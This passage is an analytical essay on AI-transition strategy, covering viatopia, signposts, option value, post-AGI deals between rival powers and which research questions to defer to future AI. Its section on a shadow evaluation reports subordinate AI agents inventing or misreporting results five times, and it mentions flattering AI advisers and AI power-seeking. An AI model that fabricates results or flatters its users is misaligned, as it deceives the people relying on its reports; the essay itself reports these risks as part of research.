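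A negative average would not justify causing extinction. Someone can think one outcome is better than another and still think it would be wrong to cause it, and nobody has good enough estimates of the worst futures to be confident that the average is negative. People who disagree about whether the average is positive or negative can still agree to work on making terrible surviving futures less likely without making survival less likely, because that raises *V* either way.

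## Choosing an intermediate target when the final goal is unknown

Planners who want to improve the futures in which humanity survives need a goal, but people disagree deeply about which futures are best. Planners can pick an ideal anyway, give up on distant goals, or aim for an intermediate state from which later generations could work out for themselves which future to pursue.

### Ideal societies, urgent problems and waystations

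*Utopianism* is the view that people should design an ideal society and then build it. Its supporters can argue that every rational plan needs a goal, because without one nobody can tell whether a reform is progress. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) answers that every generation since Plato has included people who were sure they knew what a perfect society was, and that their descendants found obvious faults in it. He expects any utopia designed today to look abhorrent to wiser people later. Lock-in would make that mistake much worse, because later people might be unable to correct it.

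The philosopher Karl Popper recommended *piecemeal engineering*, which means fixing the most urgent evils one at a time. He thought people agree more easily about present evils than about ideals, and that small reforms let them notice their errors. The futurist Kevin Kelly's *protopianism* similarly aims to make society a little better each year, with no final state in view. MacAskill likens this approach to a hill-climbing algorithm, which always takes a small step upwards. The algorithm needs no map, but it can get stuck on a low hill if reaching a higher one requires going down first.

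Popper's method of fixing the most urgent problem first depends on feedback, which would be scarce if a century of technology arrived in a decade. MacAskill's own objection is that many huge problems would arrive at once. The method does not settle whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, and he worries that it would favour quick wins.

His alternative is *viatopia*, which Forethought's copy of the same essay, *Viatopia* (2026), defines as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". The word means "by way of this place". A teenager who doesn't know what career to choose can still see that a good education will help, and lost travellers can head for higher ground before they know where they should end up.

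### What viatopia would contain

The political philosopher John Rawls used the term *primary goods* for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and material wealth. MacAskill suggests that there are also *societal primary goods*, which benefit a society whatever future its members are trying to reach. His provisional list consists of material abundance, scientific and technological capability, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and very low levels of catastrophic risk.

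A society could have all of these and still choose badly, so he adds conditions that would help it choose better. It should keep a wide variety of futures possible, help people reflect on their values, and organise debate so that better arguments win over time. Its decision procedures should help people get as much as possible of what they value, and these arrangements should be hard to overturn.

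Stability and openness conflict to some extent. A society that makes its institutions nearly impossible to overturn has all but ruled out any future that would need different ones. A constitution that protects free speech but allows amendments is a familiar compromise, though MacAskill doesn't say how hard it should be to amend.

The best-known version of viatopia is the *long reflection*, which MacAskill and Toby Ord promoted before the term "viatopia" existed. It is a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what the most flourishing society would be. MacAskill now treats it as one proposal among several and warns against assuming that viatopia must last a long time. The reflection might be short if superintelligence can do a great deal of thinking quickly.

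Other versions rely less on debate. The philosopher Robert Nozick described a "meta-utopia" of many communities, each pursuing its own ideal. People may leave their community but may not impose its ideal on anyone else. In MacAskill's variant, the best societies gradually win out because people choose to live in them. This works only for those who can move, so it would do little for digital minds that somebody owns.

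MacAskill also defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Today's society scores 8% on his illustrative figures for survival and flourishing. If the chance of survival stayed at 80%, the average surviving future would have to be worth 62.5% of the best feasible one to reach the 50% threshold.

By this definition, a society with a 60% chance of the best feasible outcome and a 40% chance of extinction is a viatopia, even though its catastrophic risk is not low. For people who don't think value can be measured this way, MacAskill offers another definition, under which a viatopia has a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. This definition excludes the risky society and is closer to what the word suggests.

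### Disagreement about what counts as on track

An intermediate target postpones the question of what is ultimately best but doesn't fully avoid it. Suppose a society is certain to become a common-sense utopia within our solar system and to stay that way. Someone who thinks such a future is worth 80% of the best feasible one should call this society a viatopia, while someone who takes the linear view should regard it as a disaster. These two can still cooperate on preventing a nuclear war, but they would disagree about whether to keep space open for settlement.

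In the comments on MacAskill's essay, David Mathers asks why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. The analogy to a teenager's education is only a partial answer. We know that education keeps options open because we have watched millions of students grow up, but we have no such evidence about how a society gets from superintelligence to a near-best future. Mathers also notes that the essay leaves out concentration of power. This is a serious gap, because a dictator could provide every societal primary good on the list.

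Wei Dai, another commenter, doubts that we can make better arguments win when people disagree about which arguments are better. He thinks most people lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and that AI may make this worse. He believes a solution would require at least a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that is convincing enough for everyone to accept. If he is right, people could finish a long reflection confident in the wrong conclusions. But his requirement may be too strict for a viatopia of many communities, which would need to agree on how to live side by side but could leave the deeper questions open.

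A commenter, Simon, proposes markets as a route to viatopia. Governments would prevent any single superintelligence from dominating and would tax activities that harm others, and a good future would emerge without anyone designing it. Ord objects that the relevant economic theorem guarantees only that nobody can gain without someone else losing. An economy in which one person has a wonderful life and eight billion are miserable can meet that condition. Simon agrees that the plan would have to include redistribution, so somebody would still have to decide what a fair distribution is.

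Other critics doubt that anyone would choose viatopia. One reader of Forethought's newsletter objects to the word "we", arguing that most people are unwilling or unable to discuss where society should go and the rest cannot agree. Another expects too little public will to slow down, and asks how AI companies and the people they affect will reach agreement before irreversible changes begin. *Viatopia and Buy-In* argues that most people are content once their main needs are met, so advanced AI could satisfy them easily while society prevents catastrophes and keeps reflecting. This could reduce opposition once AI has produced abundance, but it helps less with earlier decisions, which a few companies and governments will make while competing with one another.

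Tristan Katz objects to the idea of a positive vision. He argues that if the transition to superintelligence is extremely dangerous, writers should say clearly that what they are describing should be delayed until it is safe. Jonas Hallgren replies that this assumes delay is possible, and that people find it easier to act on a picture of what they want than on a warning. Both could be right, because MacAskill's list does not require anyone to build superintelligence soon.

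MacAskill promised later essays on what viatopia would look like in concrete terms. As of mid-June 2026, Forethought's page of his publications listed none with that subject in the title, but it did list pieces on institutions that a viatopia might need, such as a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion.

### Aims that people can steer by

Bostrom had already discussed choosing intermediate aims in his 2014 talk on crucial considerations. He calls them *signposts*, and thinks a good one must be visible from afar, so that people can tell whether a particular action moves them towards it. They must also have strong reason to be sure whether reaching it would be good or bad overall.

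These qualities tend to conflict. "Maximise expected value" certainly has the right sign but gives almost no help in choosing an action. "Maximise the number of people in this room" is easy to follow, but nobody knows whether doing so would make the world better.

A simple model shows why a compromise can beat both extremes. Let *a* be the chance of judging correctly whether an action promotes the aim, and *b* the chance that promoting the aim is good. If the two are independent, and hindering a bad aim is good, an action that seems to promote the aim turns out well with probability

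$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

Maximising expected value scores 100% for sign (*b*) but might score only 52% for visibility (*a*), so actions that seem to promote it would turn out well 52% of the time. Filling the room scores 100% for visibility and 50% for sign, which gives 50%. If international cooperation scores 80% for visibility and 85% for sign, the result is 71%.

Viatopia's exact definition is an expected-value threshold, so it has nearly the same weakness as "maximise expected value". People would have to use the items on MacAskill's list as a guide, and Bostrom is unsure whether some of them are good or bad overall. He finds it very hard to tell whether faster economic growth is good, although growth is how societies become abundant. He is also unsure about preventing small and medium-sized catastrophes, because a small disaster might prompt people to build defences against a larger one.

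Much of this conflict disappears once we consider timing. Bostrom thinks the best possible world needs huge amounts of technology, insight and coordination, but that people may want more insight and coordination *before* they get certain technologies. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can rest safely on the launch pad or travel safely through space, but one that burns just enough fuel to hover will eventually fall. The goods a society will ultimately need may therefore be harmful if they arrive in the wrong order, and MacAskill's list doesn't give an order.

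### Directions without a destination

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, try to do without a shared target. They ask how the special circumstances of superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever those are now. They call the result a "vector field", after the mathematical term for a map that assigns a direction to every point. For example, they would look for a simple function *f* such that someone who gives economic equality a weight of *X* today should give it a weight of *f*(*X*) during the transition. If *f* adds 3, an egalitarian moves from 8 to 11 and a libertarian from 1 to 4. They still disagree, but both have reason to support somewhat more redistribution.

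Bostrom and colleagues argue that the benefits of superintelligence should be shared widely, partly because everyone would share the danger of building it. That includes a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI, so anyone who cares about fairness should want her to benefit too. Another of their arguments is that abundance would make generosity cheap. At 2018 population levels, a yearly income of $40,000 for everyone would take 5% of world output if output were 50 to 75 times what it was in 2017. It would then matter much less whether the rich give 1% or 10% than whether they give anything at all. Bostrom and colleagues call a guaranteed minimum of generosity *epsilon-magnanimity*, after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

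They also recommend preventing the mistreatment of digital minds and agreeing in advance on how many to create. Governments should be able to make wise decisions quickly, or should slow the technology enough for ordinary procedures to work. Rules and norms should be easy to adapt.

Some of these recommendations, especially those about safety, coordination and wisdom, strongly resemble MacAskill's. The main difference is that nobody has to judge whether society as a whole is on track to follow these. A government can adopt epsilon-magnanimity without knowing whether the future will be worth 8% or 50% of the best feasible one.

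The drawback is that directions can conflict, and a vector field doesn't specify how far to go in each. Bostrom and colleagues want individuals to keep control over their own lives and want to avoid unnecessary concentration of power. But they also recommend *conditional stabilization*, which means taking drastic measures in time if nothing else could prevent a global catastrophe. This might require intensive global surveillance or a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. People who agree on both aims could still disagree about whether to create such a power before they know they need it.

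### What keeping options open requires

The long reflection and viatopia both rely on *option value*, the value of keeping choices open until more is known. It depends heavily on who will make the later choice. Suppose people could commit now to a decent future worth 40% of the best feasible one. If they keep their options open, later decision-makers might choose a future worth 90%, but otherwise society drifts into one worth 10%. Let *q* be the probability that the later choice goes well. Waiting is better if

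$$90q + 10(1-q) > 40$$

which requires *q* to be above 37.5%. Later people must be *able* to find the better future and *willing* to choose it. If there is a 70% chance that they are able, and a 50% chance that they are willing if able, *q* is only 35%, and committing now is better. Raising the 70% to 75% with cleverer AI advisers would just about reverse the answer, but so would a small increase in the chance that people want to follow good advice.

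These figures leave out futures worse than extinction, which keeping options open can also allow. If even 2% of the later choices led to a future worth −500%, they would subtract 10 points from the value of waiting, and more once we count the better choices they displaced. It would then be worth closing those options while leaving the rest open. Laws against slavery close off options in this way, and few people regret losing them.

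Options may also disappear unless somebody protects them. Under real options theory, investors should delay a risky, irreversible investment when they are very uncertain, because they may learn something useful by waiting. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, observes that the United States and China are doing the opposite, accelerating investment in AI although they acknowledge that it could cause a global catastrophe. He explains this with a preemption game, in which each player fears that the other will move first. An investor who owns an oil field can wait for better prices because nobody else may drill there, but if a state waits to build superintelligence, its rival may make the choice first.

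To keep the option of waiting, states would therefore need binding rules and a way to enforce them. An enforcer strong enough to stop anyone from taking control of the future might also be able to take control itself. Weaker enforcement, such as sanctions, is less dangerous but also less able to stop a determined state.

Delaying one technology also leaves other choices unprotected. According to *FP! Week In Review #41*, the preferred plan in the scenario *AI 2040* is an American–Chinese deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the meantime, output would double every year on average for part of the 2030s and employment would fall to 12%. The newsletter calls these economic assumptions absurd. If they were right, people could still choose not to build superintelligence, but by 2040 most would have lost the bargaining power that comes from their work, and with it much of their say in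 that choice.

### Deals that disappear if everyone waits

Sometimes waiting destroys an option. Moorhouse (2026), in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, argues that some mutually beneficial deals depend on neither party knowing the outcome. For example, a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a lightning policy only if they agree on it before lightning strikes.

In his main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody can resist the leader. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each government values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, so going from 10 to 100 units is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. Its utility is therefore log₁₀ of its resources, which is 4 for the winner and 0 for the loser. The race has an expected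 utility of 2 for each side, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would guarantee each side 5,000 units.

If *p* is the probability that the United States wins, it will accept any guarantee above 10^(4*p*) units, and China any guarantee above 10^(4(1−*p*)). What remains after both have received their minimum is the surplus from a deal:

$$S(p) = 10{,}000 - 10^{4p} - 10^{4(1-p)}$$

| Chance that the United States wins | Least it would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
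|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,980 | 2.5 | 6,020 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,690 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 880 |

The surplus shrinks as the odds become more lopsided, and disappears once the winner is known. Suppose the odds are even today, but both sides know that next year's evidence will make one of them a 90% favourite. Waiting a year will reduce the surplus from 9,800 to 6,020, whichever side becomes the favourite. Moorhouse shows that the expected surplus never grows with time, even if one side is already ahead. If a leader hopes for better terms later, the other side can offer it a larger share now, and both still gain.

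Simon asked MacAskill when someone aiming for viatopia would do anything that a protopian would not, and such a deal is one example. Nobody suffers today from the lack of a treaty on dividing the stars, so protopians, who work on the most urgent problems first, would not pursue one until the division became urgent, and by then it would be too late for a deal.

How much the governments gain from a deal depends on their attitude to risk. If they valued resources in direct proportion to the amount, an even chance of 10,000 units would be worth about as much as a certain 5,000, and a deal would gain them nothing. Overconfidence need not prevent a deal. If each side thought it had an 80% chance of winning, each would insist on at least about 1,585 units, which leaves plenty to share. A side would reject an even split only if it put its own chance of winning above about 92%.

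Enforcement is harder, because a state about to win has a strong incentive to break its promise. Moorhouse considers having both sides grow in step so that neither can pull ahead, building AI systems that automatically punish violations, and jointly creating a force to uphold the treaty. All three depend on inspections that can detect secret work. He is unsure whether any of them would succeed, but is more hopeful than not. A deal can still be worth signing even if it might fail. If a government has even odds of winning, and a failed deal always leaves it with the loser's single unit, it should sign an even split when the deal has more than about a 54% chance of holding, since 54% of log₁₀ 5,000 is 2.

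Individuals could make similar deals about moral questions. In another of Moorhouse's examples, Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is correct, and that resources would do 100 times as much good if it is. Ben thinks the theory equally likely but values resources the same either way. Each will have 50 units. Ben promises to give Ava all his units if the theory proves correct, and she promises to give him 6 of hers if it doesn't. Ben's expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4, and Ava's expected impact rises from 545 to about 1,040. If they had waited for the long reflection to settle the question, one of them would have had nothing to gain from the trade.

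People may sign deals they later recognise as foolish. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth in the 1990s, most people sold them almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became enormously rich. Moorhouse suggests testing whether people understand a deal before they sign it, and allowing courts or AI arbitrators to cancel deals that were unwise given what the parties could have known. The losing side will always have a motive to claim that its deal was unwise, so arbitrators would need to distinguish bad reasoning from bad luck.

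Waiting also has dangers. Bostrom and colleagues warn that AI may become able to persuade almost anyone to accept almost any deal, after which consent would no longer show that a deal is fair. They suggest that consent might then count only if the person has a qualified AI adviser. People who sign before AI becomes that persuasive know less about the future, but their consent is easier to trust.

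Moorhouse also proposes a cap on how much anyone can commit, such as 10% of a person's eventual claim on future resources. In the example of the two powers, if the winner had to give the loser 10% of its resources, each side's prospects would be as good as a guarantee of about 3,000 units, compared with 100 in an unrestricted race and 5,000 under an even split. With a 1% commitment, the figure would still be about 1,000. A modest treaty would leave most of the future undecided and would be easier to enforce, because the winner would gain much less by breaking it.

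## Which questions to answer now and which to leave for later

Planners can *defer* research questions to later people and AI systems that will be better placed to answer them, much as a modest treaty leaves most decisions to later generations. Deferral saves effort if the answers come in time, but some decisions will have to be made before those people and systems can help.

### The value of an earlier answer

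According to *Superintelligence 29*, Bostrom suggests in the last chapter of *Superintelligence* that we think of a discovery as making information available earlier. If a mathematician proves a theorem this year that somebody else would have proved in 2046, the world gains 20 years of knowing it. Having the answer earlier makes little difference for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, and later people or machines will probably be better at answering them. Bostrom therefore recommends working on problems where timing matters, such as AI safety.

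Getting an answer before the decision that depends on it matters more than getting it many years sooner. If a government must choose its policy in 2030, research that brings an answer forward from 2032 to 2029 can change the policy. Bringing an answer forward from 2045 to 2031 saves 14 years instead of three, but the answer still comes too late to affect the choice.

People who leave a question for later may not know when they must answer it. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared working on the danger of AI turning evil to working on overpopulation on Mars. A commenter on *Superintelligence 29* found this partly reasonable, but pointed out that overcrowding on Mars would be obvious as it developed, while the moment when useful safety research becomes possible might not be, and might come too late. The commenter suggested that sceptical researchers name in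 advance a test result or expert forecast that would persuade them to start.

### Until strategic research grows a hundredfold

*Which questions can’t we punt?* (that is, put off), posted on the EA Forum on 23 February 2026 by Forethought researcher Lizka Vaintrob, applies Bostrom's idea to research on AI strategy. Vaintrob and her co-authors think there are more open questions than today's researchers have time for. They expect AI, and the human attention it attracts, to enormously increase the capacity for strategic research. Work done today could then become far less valuable, unless it informs a decision made before that increase or helps bring the increase about sooner.

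They define the early period of the AI transition as lasting until a month or two after strategic research capacity reaches 100 times today's level. The extra month or two gives the new capacity time to produce results. They guess this will take about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. Ten times as many people, each ten times as productive with AI help, would be enough to reach that level.

On this definition, how much happens in the early period depends on the order in which AI gains its abilities. If it becomes good at strategy early, people may face few major decisions before they have its help, but if engineering and persuasion come first, they may have to make many of the largest decisions without it. Vaintrob and her co-authors also assume that small transformations usually come before large ones. If superintelligence arrived very suddenly, people would face it within the early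 period, and many questions that look safe to postpone would be urgent.

The post groups its priority questions into five clusters:

- How the early period will unfold, including which AI abilities will arrive first, whether a few companies will dominate and which institutions will still matter.
- Which dangers will come early, such as power-seeking by AI that is not yet superintelligent, and which checks and balances will stop working as AI takes on a larger role in society.
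- What would put society in a good position for later. The post looks ahead roughly to the point where the world economy has grown a hundredfold, because its authors distrust reasoning about what lies much further off.
- What people can influence now, such as which uses of AI come first and how well society reasons collectively.
- Which basic concepts need work, such as what kind of thing an AI system is and how to think about a system made up of other systems.

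The last cluster has the least obvious connection to a deadline. Vaintrob and her co-authors include it partly because AI may learn to do research with existing concepts before it can devise better ones. If so, concepts that people develop now would improve a great deal of later AI research. One commenter was sceptical because such work is slow and hard to evaluate.

### What to keep and what to postpone

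The post recommends postponing each question about issues that arise late in the transition unless there is a specific reason to work on it now. It is not enough that an area is important and has attracted few researchers. This still leaves some work to do now in every area.

| Area | What the post would postpone | What it would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment of superintelligence | Plans that assume superintelligence arrives in a world otherwise much like ours | Risks from earlier misaligned systems, AI that people can trust with harder tasks, and better concepts |
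| Space governance | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division | Some study of what might happen next, and perhaps concepts and coalitions |
| AI welfare | Exactly how companies should respond when models report on their own condition | When AI systems might deserve moral concern, which early decisions will be hard to reverse, and provisional protections |
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker AI that could lead to the next legal system |

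Vaintrob and her co-authors also recommend a quick first attempt at many of the postponed questions, in case they have misjudged the timing.

The post's advice on AI welfare assumes that digital minds deserving moral concern will not exist in large numbers very soon. A commenter thinks the best reason to work on the subject now is to stop bad norms from becoming fixed, or to establish good ones that impose little burden. The post's exception for decisions that are hard to reverse seems to cover this.

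The advice to postpone work on space governance is harder to defend. Vaintrob and her co-authors expect people to make long-lasting deals about the future only after the early period, when they will have much better advice. But, as Moorhouse argues, rivals can gain most from agreeing to divide future resources while neither knows who will win. They would therefore need to make such a deal before one side becomes the clear favourite, which could happen before strategic research has grown a hundredfold. Anyone who wants to postpone the subject needs some reason to think the odds will stay close until then.

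### What a chance of later help does to work today

Toby Ord raised a numerical objection in the comments. Suppose there is an even chance that AI will make possible more than 100 times as much work on some late-stage question as people could do beforehand, and will do so before anyone needs the answer. Otherwise, hardly any extra work gets done, perhaps because the intelligence explosion takes place inside a company that ignores the question, or because people need the answer sooner than they expected.

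Let *q* be the probability that the extra work gets done, and *v* the value of a contribution today if it does not. If a hundredfold increase in work makes each contribution worth a hundredth as much, the expected value of contributing today is

$$(1-q)\,v + q\,\frac{v}{100}$$

The contribution keeps about half its value when *q* is 50% and about 11% when *q* is 90%. Ord thinks it is not unusual for the best project in one field to be more than twice as good as the best in another, so halving a project's value often won't be enough to justify switching. Timing is therefore an important factor in choosing what to work on, but it does not rule out whole subjects.

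Ord also considered how researchers as a group should divide their time. He assumed *logarithmic returns*, which means that an extra unit of work on a topic is worth *w*/*x*, where *w* is the topic's importance and *x* is the total work on it so far. If later AI work has probability *q* of making that extra unit obsolete, its expected value is (1 − *q*)*w*/*x*. The best division makes this value equal for every topic, so each topic should receive work in proportion to (1 − *q*)*w*.

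Suppose 32 researchers are choosing among three equally important topics, for which *q* is 0%, 50% and 90% respectively. Twenty should work on the first, ten on the second and two on the third. If only one person were working on the third topic and 20 on the first, a newcomer would do twice as much good by joining the third as the first, because 0.1/1 is twice 1/20. A neglected topic can therefore deserve more work now even if AI will probably take it over. Ord concludes that late-stage questions should get more attention than the post suggests.

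He noted that his all-or-nothing assumption might affect the result and was unsure how best to relax it. One way is to average over several possible amounts of later work. Suppose that by the time people need an answer, the total work on the question is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100 times what it would have been without AI. A contribution today is then worth, on average,

$$\frac{1 + 0.1 + 0.01}{3} = 37\%$$

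of its original value. The average amount of work is 37 times as large, so it would be easy to conclude that a contribution keeps only 1/37 of its value, or under 3%. But most of the value of working today comes from the case where little help arrives, and the average amount of later work hides that case.

### Planning for the worlds without help

*What would adults in the room know about AI risk* describes a retreat session that Owen Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob ran on which questions need answers soon. In his reply to Ord, Cotton-Barratt accepted the arithmetic but had doubts about treating the chance of later AI help as a simple discount. Work on a late-stage question matters mainly in worlds where AI help does not arrive in time, so planners should ask how much influence they would have in those worlds.

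He expects such worlds to go significantly worse than the others but is unsure whether people today have more or less influence over them. Suppose *q* is 90%, so the work matters in one world out of ten. If a contribution does five times as much good there as first estimated, it keeps about half its value. If little can be done to improve those worlds and it does only a fifth as much good, it keeps about 2%, ignoring its small value in the other worlds. How much influence people have over these worlds could therefore matter more than whether *q* is 50% or 90%.

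Ord agreed that this is technically the right approach, but thought it harder to use when choosing a topic than when doing the work. A researcher who has already chosen a late-stage question can write for readers who will have no advanced AI to consult.

People might also be able to make timely AI advice more likely. Suppose a decision would be worth 100 units with good AI advice and 20 without it, and the chance of getting the advice is 50%. Raising that chance to 55% adds 0.05 × 80 = 4 units of expected value. Research that improves the unaided decision from 20 to 26 adds only 3, because the decision is unaided only half the time. Another commenter wondered whether Forethought should do strategy at all, instead of concentrating on handing it over to AI successfully. In practice, doing strategy and preparing to hand it over overlap, because good human research can show AI developers what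 to aim for.

Ord and Cotton-Barratt disagreed about how high *q* can reasonably be. Ord finds it hard to be more than 90% confident that a large amount of AI analysis will arrive in time, except on a few topics. Cotton-Barratt thinks higher confidence is often justified. He suggests that people before the Industrial Revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would have much more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon. The disagreement matters because raising *q* from 90% to 99% cuts the value of a contribution from about 11% of the original to 2%.

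The Moon comparison is most persuasive for tasks that are much harder to do than to give advice about, which probably include settling other galaxies. It is less persuasive for dangers that AI brings closer as fast as it improves the advice, such as a rigged election or a cheap new weapon.

### Deadlines before superintelligence

Some people make a simpler case for deferral, arguing that we should work only on alignment because a misaligned superintelligence will take over and nothing else will matter, while an aligned one can solve our other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse respond to this in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, agreeing that some work can wait. If AI will soon find new drugs much faster, for example, searching for them by hand has limited value now. They would also leave most preparation for nanotechnology until later, though they want a few people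 to develop expertise in it.

But some dangers may arrive before AI can manage them. AI may disrupt public debate before anyone can use AI to manage the disruption well. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect that people will be able to seize power with AI's help before AI could seize it alone, because those people would already have some power.

People can sometimes postpone the deadline for a decision. For example, a temporary agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System would give them time to consult superintelligence about how to share the stars. The agreement itself has to come early.

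Rules for a new technology can also set precedents that outlast their original circumstances. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many drones they build later. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of space by around 2027. They thought these might settle who owns the proceeds of asteroid mining and so influence how people divide more distant resources. For this reason, they are keener than Vaintrob and her co-authors to work on space governance now. The strength of their case depends largely on whether rules for asteroids would still restrain anyone who could reach other stars.

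Other preparations take a long time. Suppose countries need a treaty in five years, negotiations take three, and good AI advice will be available in four. They then have to start negotiating two years before the advice arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would always speed up such negotiations dramatically. Training officials takes time too. Political leaders and chief executives often hold their posts for years, so the people in charge during an intelligence explosion may be those whom voters and boards chose before it began.

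Some influence also expires. Machine-learning researchers could agree not to work for companies or governments that behave recklessly, but they will lose most of this bargaining power once AI can do their jobs. Similarly, nearly everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should control the government. But once it is clear who could gain such control, those people will have a reason to oppose restrictions on it.

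The argument for deferral applies best to problems that people can solve by thinking. A commenter on Vaintrob's post pointed out that strategy is almost entirely this kind of problem, whereas defences against engineered diseases take time to build. Someone could therefore postpone a question about pandemic governance and still fund disease monitoring now.

### Whether AI can do open-ended research

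Leaving a question for AI to answer later assumes that AI will become good at questions with no answer key. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that in most tests of AI research, an agent instead tries to improve a fixed score, and a program checks the result. Agents have beaten expert humans at some of these tasks, such as making a small language model train faster, but there is no such score for whether slowing AI is wise.

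Other developers have submitted AI-written papers to academic reviewers. In 2025, a system called AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Intology reported that a major language-processing conference had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

Kirgis and colleagues consider such acceptances weak evidence. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees reached different decisions on roughly a quarter of them. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

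They therefore tried what they call a *shadow evaluation*. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data differ from the data it was built for. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and web access. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

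Both rejected it. On a scale of one to six, the personas paper got a two and the other a one. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing equipment, although most of the twelve collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The reviewers also found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but the problems began when those ideas failed.

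The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting a shift in the data, found that none worked, and wrote a paper arguing that no signal inside the model would help. The paper's reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". Neither agent went back to the beginning, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

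AI reviewers did warn the agents. They raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own review system never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers. It is unclear whether the stricter AI reviewers can recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

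Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-shift test with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, to check whether the first set-up had caused the failure. The new agent found a better dataset but again failed to produce a new contribution. It used up its model budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, leaving little for testing the best one properly.

These failures would be especially harmful in a search for crucial considerations. An agent that refuted all six objections it tried against a plan, then concluded that no good objection existed, would make the same mistake as the data-shift agent. If an agent found a fatal objection but only added a caveat, the plan would stay in place when planners should drop it.

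But two machine learning papers are a small sample, and strategy is a different field. Strategists usually can't run an experiment to find a mistake, which may make strategy harder for AI, though it also requires less engineering. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the project's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They invited other experts to judge the results and released most of the material, including the reviews.

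The models have also improved since then, and Anthropic's staff have reported much larger productivity gains from a newer internal model. Higher productivity doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, but a planner should not assume that the agents' weaknesses will last for years. The experiment is better evidence that engineering ability can far exceed research judgement, which is one way deferral could fail.

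### How deferral could fail

If AI's abilities remain this uneven, new technologies may arrive long before good advice about them. The early period would then last longer and contain more of the important decisions. Planners who use Vaintrob's definition should therefore postpone fewer questions, even if they expect AI to advance quickly overall.

The people who need good AI may also lack access to it. Ord mentions that outside researchers could be without the best tools. This has already happened on a small scale. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. Such limits can be sensible, but they leave outsiders less able to check a company's plans. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that only company leaders or a few influential people might have superintelligent advisers, which would make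 those people hard to hold accountable.

Advice can also be untrustworthy in ways that its users like. An AI adviser might flatter a politician by confirming their beliefs, or help with any scheme for personal advantage. Developers could instead build one that challenges its users and refuses to help with such schemes. MacAskill and Moorhouse think early decisions about an AI's character could shape later, more powerful advisers. For instance, if developers tell an AI to obey both the US Constitution and the president, they need to decide beforehand how it should respond to an order that may be unconstitutional, and how sure it must be before refusing.

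The agents in the shadow evaluations were fairly honest. They abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and although subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, the supervising agent caught every case. Poor judgement was the larger problem. An honest adviser with poor judgement may be harder to guard against than a dishonest one, because people inspecting its work would find nothing it had tried to hide.

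Finally, good advice may come too late to use. Ord points out that people need time to get used to a new idea before they act on it. If an AI shows in March that a treaty is dangerous, governments that plan to sign it in April may sign it anyway.

Deferral therefore works only if AI is good at the question, available to the right people, trustworthy and early enough. If each condition has an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is only 66%. Each would need a chance of about 97% for the combined chance to reach 90%. The conditions may well be linked, since a government that prepares for one may prepare for the others, and this would raise the combined chance. Even so, Ord's hesitation to go above 90% is understandable.

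There may also be questions that people should answer for themselves even if AI could answer them well. *What would adults in the room know about AI risk* raises concerns about mistakes in both directions and calls for a principled view of which questions AI *can* answer safely and which ones humans *ought* to answer. Choosing a society's values is a plausible example of a question humans ought to answer, though an AI could still explain the options and point out mistakes.

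Some early work is useful even on questions that people intend to hand over to AI. A commenter on Vaintrob's post compares this to hiring, which is easier when the employer knows how to do the job. In the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues could get a detailed verdict on the agents' papers because their graders had spent months on the same questions. If nobody has seriously worked on a strategic question before AI answers it, there will be no graders with that experience.

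## Dividing effort when nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive

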